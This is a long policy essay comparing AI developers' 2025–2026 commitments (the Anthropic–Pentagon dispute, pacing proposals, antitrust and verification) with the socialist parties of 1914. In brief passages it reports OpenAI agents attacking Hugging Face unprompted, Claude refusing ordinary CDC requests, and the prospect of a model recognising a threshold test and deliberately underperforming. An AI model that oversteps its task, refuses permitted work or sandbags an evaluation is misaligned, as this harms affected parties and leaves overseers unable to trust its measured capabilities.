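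National loyalty in 1914 combined three motives that are easier to separate in AI developers. Some socialists wanted their country to win, many feared what the state would do to their organisations, and German socialists argued that the tsar would win if they held back. A company that drops a promise out of patriotism has changed its mind, while one that drops it out of fear of its government might have kept it if the courts had offered reliable protection. A company that fears a worse rival may still believe in the promise but want some assurance about the rival before keeping it.

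### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

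In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But the old list named things Google would not do, so an outsider could have recognised a breach. Google now promises to weigh benefits against risks, and it is hard to catch a company breaking that kind of promise.

Google's stated reasons were patriotism and the argument about a worse rival. It also had a commercial reason, because it was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence contracts. The post does not show how much each reason counted, but fear of punishment does not seem to have been one of them.

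### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

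In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

When Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

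Anthropic refused in public two days later, on patriotic grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) first affirmed the importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable for them. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

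The Pentagon's assurance about surveillance did not fully answer Amodei's objection, which was partly to surveillance that is legal. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. But the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit this, even if every official sincerely shared Parnell's position.

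The Pentagon had a serious case too. Elected officials and the people they appoint are supposed to decide how the military fights, and a commander cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker may dispute an order. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

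Like the Serbian socialists in 1914, Anthropic treated defending its country as separate from giving the government everything it asked for.

On the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published the new safety framework that dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Nothing suggests the two events were connected. But within one week the company gave up a promise that competition had made hard to keep, and kept another despite its government's threat to punish it for doing so. The promise it kept was much narrower. Anthropic could honour it by refusing one contract clause, while a pause could have put its position in the whole market at risk.

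### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and that he wanted to move to "a better and more patriotic service".

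The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth completed the designation the next day. In the memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

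The designation covered much less than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Before lawyers had settled its scope, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract it had refused to change.

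Anthropic knew about most of these threats before it refused, so fear of the state was not enough to make it back down. Other companies may have drawn a different lesson from what happened to it. Trade associations wrote in a brief for the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin suspended the measures in California on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

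On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic had shown that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

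Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

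Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Lin applied a 2010 law that defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's function or use. A supplier that openly restricts how its product is used fits the second definition more easily. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that even the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

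The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in government calling them a security risk, and that the Pentagon first raised that concern after the argument became public.

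They also read the incidents differently. In one case, Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

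Lin's explanation seems to fit the insults and the attempted boycott better, because they did much more than remove a supplier. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to take Claude out of military systems, because a customer may reasonably reject a product with conditions it cannot accept.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.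 Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

The appeals ruling could affect other developers' promises. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training, combined with a refusal to give up contractual limits, is enough to make a supplier a security risk, a developer that wants defence work has a reason not to make such promises. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the precedent troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

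Still, Anthropic was able to sue its government while American forces were fighting, and within 17 days a judge had suspended the measures. The SPD's leaders, who feared suppression in 1914, had no comparable hope of help from a court.

### What the rival developers did

The dispute is the closest available test of solidarity among AI companies. Hegseth made his threat more credible by telling Amodei that he had many other vendors, because Anthropic could expect to lose the work to a competitor. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel one of the developers.

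Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement included limits on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and OpenAI said the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a memo to his staff, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater".

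Amodei was hardly neutral, since he was writing about a rival on the day it replaced his company. OpenAI may have believed it could secure similar protections with less confrontation. But whatever Altman intended, the deal reduced the pressure on the Pentagon to compromise with Anthropic. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose.

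Employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic more openly than their companies did. Hundreds signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. This closely resembles an assurance game, and the signatories were trying to assure each company that the others would refuse too.

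In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the appeals court, in their personal capacities. They took some risk by supporting a competitor against a government their employers were courting. But they could not commit their companies to anything, whereas Jouhaux and Legien in 1914 could at least claim to speak for their unions.

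The industry's support for Anthropic mostly concerned the government's treatment of the company, not its two limits. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Microsoft, which had invested in Anthropic, filed one in California. The trade groups had a direct interest in the outcome because the government might designate one of their members next. A company could sincerely want Anthropic to win in court and also want to take over its contract.

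So the companies cooperated when doing so protected all of them and risked little, but they competed for the contract. The socialist parties of 1914 had less reason to behave this way because they were not competing with each other, whereas OpenAI gained a customer when Anthropic refused. The Pentagon case was therefore a harder test of solidarity than the one the socialists failed, and the result is discouraging for any promise that depends on rivals turning down work.

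### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

According to a common argument in Washington, China will take the lead in AI if American developers hold back. In its strongest form, the argument is that whoever leads in advanced AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones that slow down, and they would not slow down in return. The Chinese government would then use the lead to strengthen authoritarian rule at home and abroad. On this view, American restraint would leave equally dangerous technology in worse hands.

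Politicians and companies have used the argument against fairly mild measures. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes how President Trump postponed an executive order in May 2026 that would have set up a voluntary review of new models. Trump said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some developers to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". The group raised more than $125 million in a year.

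The evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models supports part of the second step. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. It based this on a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

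These figures cover only public models, so they leave out any lead American companies have in unreleased ones. Votes on everyday questions probably also understate the gap, because two models can draft an email equally well but differ widely in how well they write software or design an attack.

A two-week halt would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, a 30-day halt about a seventh, and a six-month pause nearly all of it. A review before release would use up less than a halt of the same length, because the developer can keep working on its next model in the meantime. So the argument is strong against a long American pause that China does not join, but very weak against testing a model for a few weeks. These estimates assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace. If they make progress partly by copying American models, they would slow down too.

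The argument about competition with China is weaker still for a single developer. If Anthropic holds back a model, OpenAI and Google remain ahead of China, so the United States loses little. Anthropic loses customers to them, but that is a commercial problem. The danger from China is a better reason to oppose a pause binding all American developers than to excuse one company for breaking its own promise.

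The Chinese threat also had little to do with one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, since monitoring Americans would not put the Pentagon ahead of China. The other use, autonomous weapons, was more relevant because an army with reliable ones might well defeat an army without them. But Amodei's main objection was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a weapon that picks the wrong targets would not help against China either.

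Others reply that the race itself is the greater danger, partly because, as *Against racing to AGI* argued, it encourages rivals to race. If a developer could lose control of an advanced system, finishing first would not protect its country. Ferguson, a historian critical of the Chinese government, compares the situation with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and wants the two governments to move quickly towards arms control for AI. This reply challenges the third step, that China would never slow down in return, but it depends on China agreeing, which a developer deciding what to do next month cannot count on.

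### China and the tsar

The German socialists used a similar argument about Russia when they voted for war credits. People who dislike the contest can still conclude from either argument that they must help their own side win.

The premise about the rival may also be true in both cases. Tsarist Russia was an autocracy that persecuted socialists, and the Chinese government suppresses dissent and monitors its citizens. But a government's repression does not determine which measures against it are justified. The German deputies' fear of Russia led them to fund a war against Belgium and France as well. Likewise, fear of Chinese power can be used to justify a contract clause about surveillance of Americans, or the removal of a voluntary review.

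Both sides can make this argument, and each can cite the other's preparations as evidence. French socialists thought of the Kaiser's army much as German socialists thought of the tsar's. A Chinese developer could reasonably argue that if it holds back, the United States will dominate the technology and use it against China. It could cite the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, quoted by Ferguson, which calls for a national strategy of "global AI dominance".

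The comparison with 1914 fails in several ways, and some of the differences strengthen the modern argument against restraint. An SPD vote against the war credits would not have helped the tsar's army, because the party could not have blocked the credits. But if all the American developers held back their best models, the United States would have less capable AI.

Other differences make the modern argument weaker. The German deputies had to decide within days, and if they underestimated the danger, their country might be invaded. AI developers are responding to a forecast about who will lead in a few years. They have months to check it and can change course when the gap narrows. Falling behind in AI could be very damaging, but it is not the same as an invasion. AI might also escape its developers' control, a risk that Germany's weapons did not pose, however bad a German victory would have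 been for its neighbours.

Public opinion differs as well. A poll that Ferguson cites found that two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI, and 76 per cent wanted regulation. Almost 80 per cent of Trump's voters thought AI needed more regulation. An American developer that slows down would probably annoy its government more than the public. The same may have been true of the SPD in the last week of July 1914, when hundreds of thousands of Germans were still demonstrating for peace. Once the country was at war, far fewer people would have supported a party that withheld its support, and a serious military crisis with China could change American opinion just as quickly.

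## Could rival developers agree to slow down, and what would hold them to it?

Rival developers could agree to slow down, but by early December 2026 no leading developer had publicly promised another that it would. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, and in November Anthropic set itself two short delays that do not depend on what others do. A stronger pact would need a clear trigger, a way to check that everyone was complying and, in the United States, some protection from competition law. Voluntary pacts in other fields have sometimes worked, though under easier conditions.

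### What the proposals of 2026 bind anyone to do

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200 signatories. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, later reported 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

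The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and reads it as a call to prepare for later coordination. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories wanted a slowdown that others could verify, because a promise would not be enough.

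The letter binds nobody. A researcher could sign it and then start a record-breaking training run without breaking his word. But it did put senior people at rival companies on record as wanting the same thing, which has some value in an assurance game. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

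In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him. Around the same time, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. This was the closest of the year's proposals to a pact between rivals, but it left the labs to set the terms.

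Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

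Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. The other two were proposals, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging". He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

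Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei. This was remarkable among people who had been feuding for years, but they do not seem to have agreed on anything beyond the need for a slowdown.

Altman might instead have made a conditional commitment, saying that if an agreed test showed a model doing most of a lab's research, and Anthropic and Google stopped training for 60 days, OpenAI would stop on the same day. Anyone could then have told when OpenAI was obliged to stop and whether it had.

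On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". Lenin thought the International's resolutions had the same kind of force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord addresses how carefully a company works but does not limit how fast it works.

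On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This time he also gave figures for what Anthropic would do alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

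The 14-day rule is a proper commitment because it has a trigger, a duty and a length, but the delay it requires is very short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

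David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Such rules might have that effect, but it is harder to see why a company with that aim would begin by delaying its own next model.

### How a conditional pact would work

If three developers signed a pact to slow down, they would first have to choose a threshold, such as a model that can do the work of most of their research staff. Anthropic has had to rewrite its own threshold for automated research twice in a year, and three companies would also have to agree on the wording. If the threshold is vague, each developer can decide that it has not been reached. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, is easier to apply, but a developer could train its model to score just below it.

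Somebody then has to measure each new model against the threshold. Suppose one model in ten crosses it, and the test catches nine in ten of those but also wrongly flags one in twenty of the others. Out of 100 models, the test will raise 9 correct alarms and 4 or 5 false ones, so about a third of the pauses will be unnecessary. The companies could make the test less sensitive, but then it would miss more dangerous models. A capable model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

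When a model passes the agreed threshold, its developer has to notify the other two. That notice turns a private policy into a pact because it triggers the other developers' obligations. It also gives away a trade secret, since the rivals learn how far ahead the leader is and that its methods work.

The companies would next have to decide who pauses. If the leader is four months ahead and pauses alone for three months, its lead shrinks to one month, but it keeps the full lead if all three companies pause together. The companies behind would therefore prefer a rule under which each developer pauses only when it reaches the threshold, while the leader would prefer a general freeze. They would also have to decide which activities to pause. A ban on releases would not stop self-improvement, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

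Finally, the pact needs a rule for ending the pause. A fixed period is simple and hard to abuse, but it may run out before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that lasts until the developer can demonstrate safety fits the purpose better, but it gives great power to whoever judges the evidence. The members also need to agree on whether cheating by one of them immediately releases the others from the pact. Immediate release protects the honest members, but it allows a false accusation to end the pact.

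How much a developer can gain by cheating depends on how quickly the others notice. If inspectors discover secret training 14 days into a 60-day pause, the developer has gained about two weeks instead of the full 60 days. Short pauses therefore need quicker inspection than long ones, and monthly checks would be nearly useless for enforcing a 14-day pause.

Jaurès's plan of July 1914 called for a strike that would be triggered by the threat of war and end when governments accepted arbitration. It had no provisions for measuring compliance or giving notice, and the French had no way to check whether German railwaymen had stopped work before French ones did.

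### Does competition law forbid a pact?

American competition law allows some cooperation on safety, but an agreement to develop or release models more slowly would be legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Sharing a method for catching dangerous behaviour would probably be allowed. But if rivals agreed to withhold better products for three months, customers would get less than competition would have given them, and the rivals would have to persuade a court that they were not acting as a cartel.

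A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The argument for slowing an AI race is uncomfortably similar.

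The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed having Congress pass an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One cited the engineers' case and objected to any test that weighed safety benefits against harm to competition. Another pointed to the long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety". The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers are informed opinion but not a representative survey of the profession.

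The experts' favourite remedy is a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop customers from suing, and a customer who wins can collect three times the damages. This is a practical worry, since nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

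Antitrust plaintiffs will need more than public statements. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and parallel behaviour is not sufficient by itself. Four executives who each say that AI should slow down are therefore fairly safe, but if they sign a document with a threshold, a duty to notify and a date for stopping, that document would be the plaintiffs' best evidence.

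Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging." Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

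Some suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would protect the leading developers' positions and save them a great deal of money on computing. But the requests for a law and for permission to coordinate are compatible, because a company that expects Congress to take two years to pass the law might well want to coordinate in the meantime.

Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have been too pessimistic and that existing law offers several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. He is probably right about shared tests and standards. A developer can also publish its own conditional policy without making an agreement with anyone, though the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a public invitation to collude as unlawful. A joint limit on the speed of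 development looks much harder to defend without a statute or a government order.

Legal risk had a similar effect in 1907, when fear of prosecution made the Stuttgart text vaguer.

### Could the companies check on each other?

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model, would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40 per cent of the time. On 1,000 such chips, it would take nearly eight years. An inspector who knows where the large clusters are, and can read their logs or electricity meters, can rule out a big secret run.

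Computing use shows much less about what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents doing research. A pact aimed at self-improvement would have to distinguish the research from the customer service, which electricity meters cannot do. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a limit that is safe one year may be too generous the next.

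Embedded evaluators could help verify a pause. Amodei wants them to have continuing access to training processes as well as finished models, and he cites the supervisors who work inside some banks. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and OpenAI had let its first ones in. If one organisation had people in both companies, it could tell each that the other's pause was real without passing on technical secrets. The present arrangements do not seem to provide for this. Each company also invited its evaluators voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave.

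The International had nothing like it. A French socialist with a seat at the SPD executive's meetings in July 1914 might have learned of Südekum's assurance to Bethmann Hollweg and warned his own party. Instead, the French had to rely on one evening's conversation with Müller.

Employees are another source of information. If 200 people know about a breach, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is about 87 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, which is doubtful because a single well-publicised dismissal can frighten all 200.

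Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Speaking out is harder for employees who want to stay. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what the company called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They dispute this, and one of them said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed. SB 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or their own company, but it doesn't cover reports to a rival that is deciding whether to keep its side of a pact.

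The SPD could have had a whistleblower too. Any of the five colleagues Südekum consulted before writing to the chancellor could have told the French, but apparently none did. They probably did not think they were hiding a breach, since the party had never promised a strike.

### What would the bills in Congress add?

A law could solve both of the companies' main difficulties, because developers that obey the same statute are not colluding and cannot withdraw when it suits them. Anthropic had been asking for one before the September essay. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard because they act slowly.

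By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a strong check on releases, but a developer could still use the unreleased model internally to build a better one, as it could under a voluntary ban on releases.

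The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to writing pacing into law. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a dangerous swarm of agents could arrive well before then, by Amodei's September estimate.

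Democrats won both houses in November and take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances. The bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. On the weekend of the September endorsements, Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers.

The US government can already make a developer suspend a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But companies have had no rule they could use to predict when the government would impose such a pause.

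The socialist parties of 1914 could not have asked for such a law, because they wanted to restrain governments and there was no higher legislature to bind them.

### Would China join?

The companies that endorsed a slowdown in September were all American. Chinese developers have reason to be wary of joining, since a general freeze would keep them in second place. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and a pause can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

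A 90-day pause would use up more than 40 per cent of a seven-month American lead. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this makes a purely domestic slowdown inadequate. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower work. He wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

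Amodei prefers to keep the United States' lead by maintaining export controls while seeking some coordination. His disagreement with Lifland depends mainly on how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei believes, the United States might manage much of it alone, especially if the controls slow China down. It cannot do so if the work takes longer, as Lifland expects.

During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions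 made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

An incident channel would be useful for the notice stage of a pact, and is more than Berlin and Paris had for their socialists. But the governments have not announced any threshold or pause that anyone could give notice of. Inspection would be harder between countries than between companies in California, because an evaluator with full access to a Chinese lab would look much like a spy to the Chinese government. Counting chips and data centres is less intrusive, so a deal would probably have to begin there.

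### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and that they had informed the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

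This is a small case of two fierce rivals jointly withholding something, though it fell well short of a pause. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies announced no such arrangement.

Several things made the agreement easier than a slowdown would be. Only two companies had to take part. Neither was giving up a product that customers were waiting for, and both depend on the same cryptography to protect their own systems. Computer security researchers already customarily report flaws privately before publishing them, so nobody had to invent a rule. The government favored restraint, unlike in the Pentagon dispute.

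Even so, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies are keeping the findings as secret as they say. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but warned against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. A third developer, perhaps a Chinese one, could find the same weaknesses and would have no obligation to the first two.

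### Three pacts that lasted longer

A pessimist could conclude from 1914 that promises without an enforcer fail as soon as keeping them requires sacrifice. The evidence from three other voluntary pacts is mixed.

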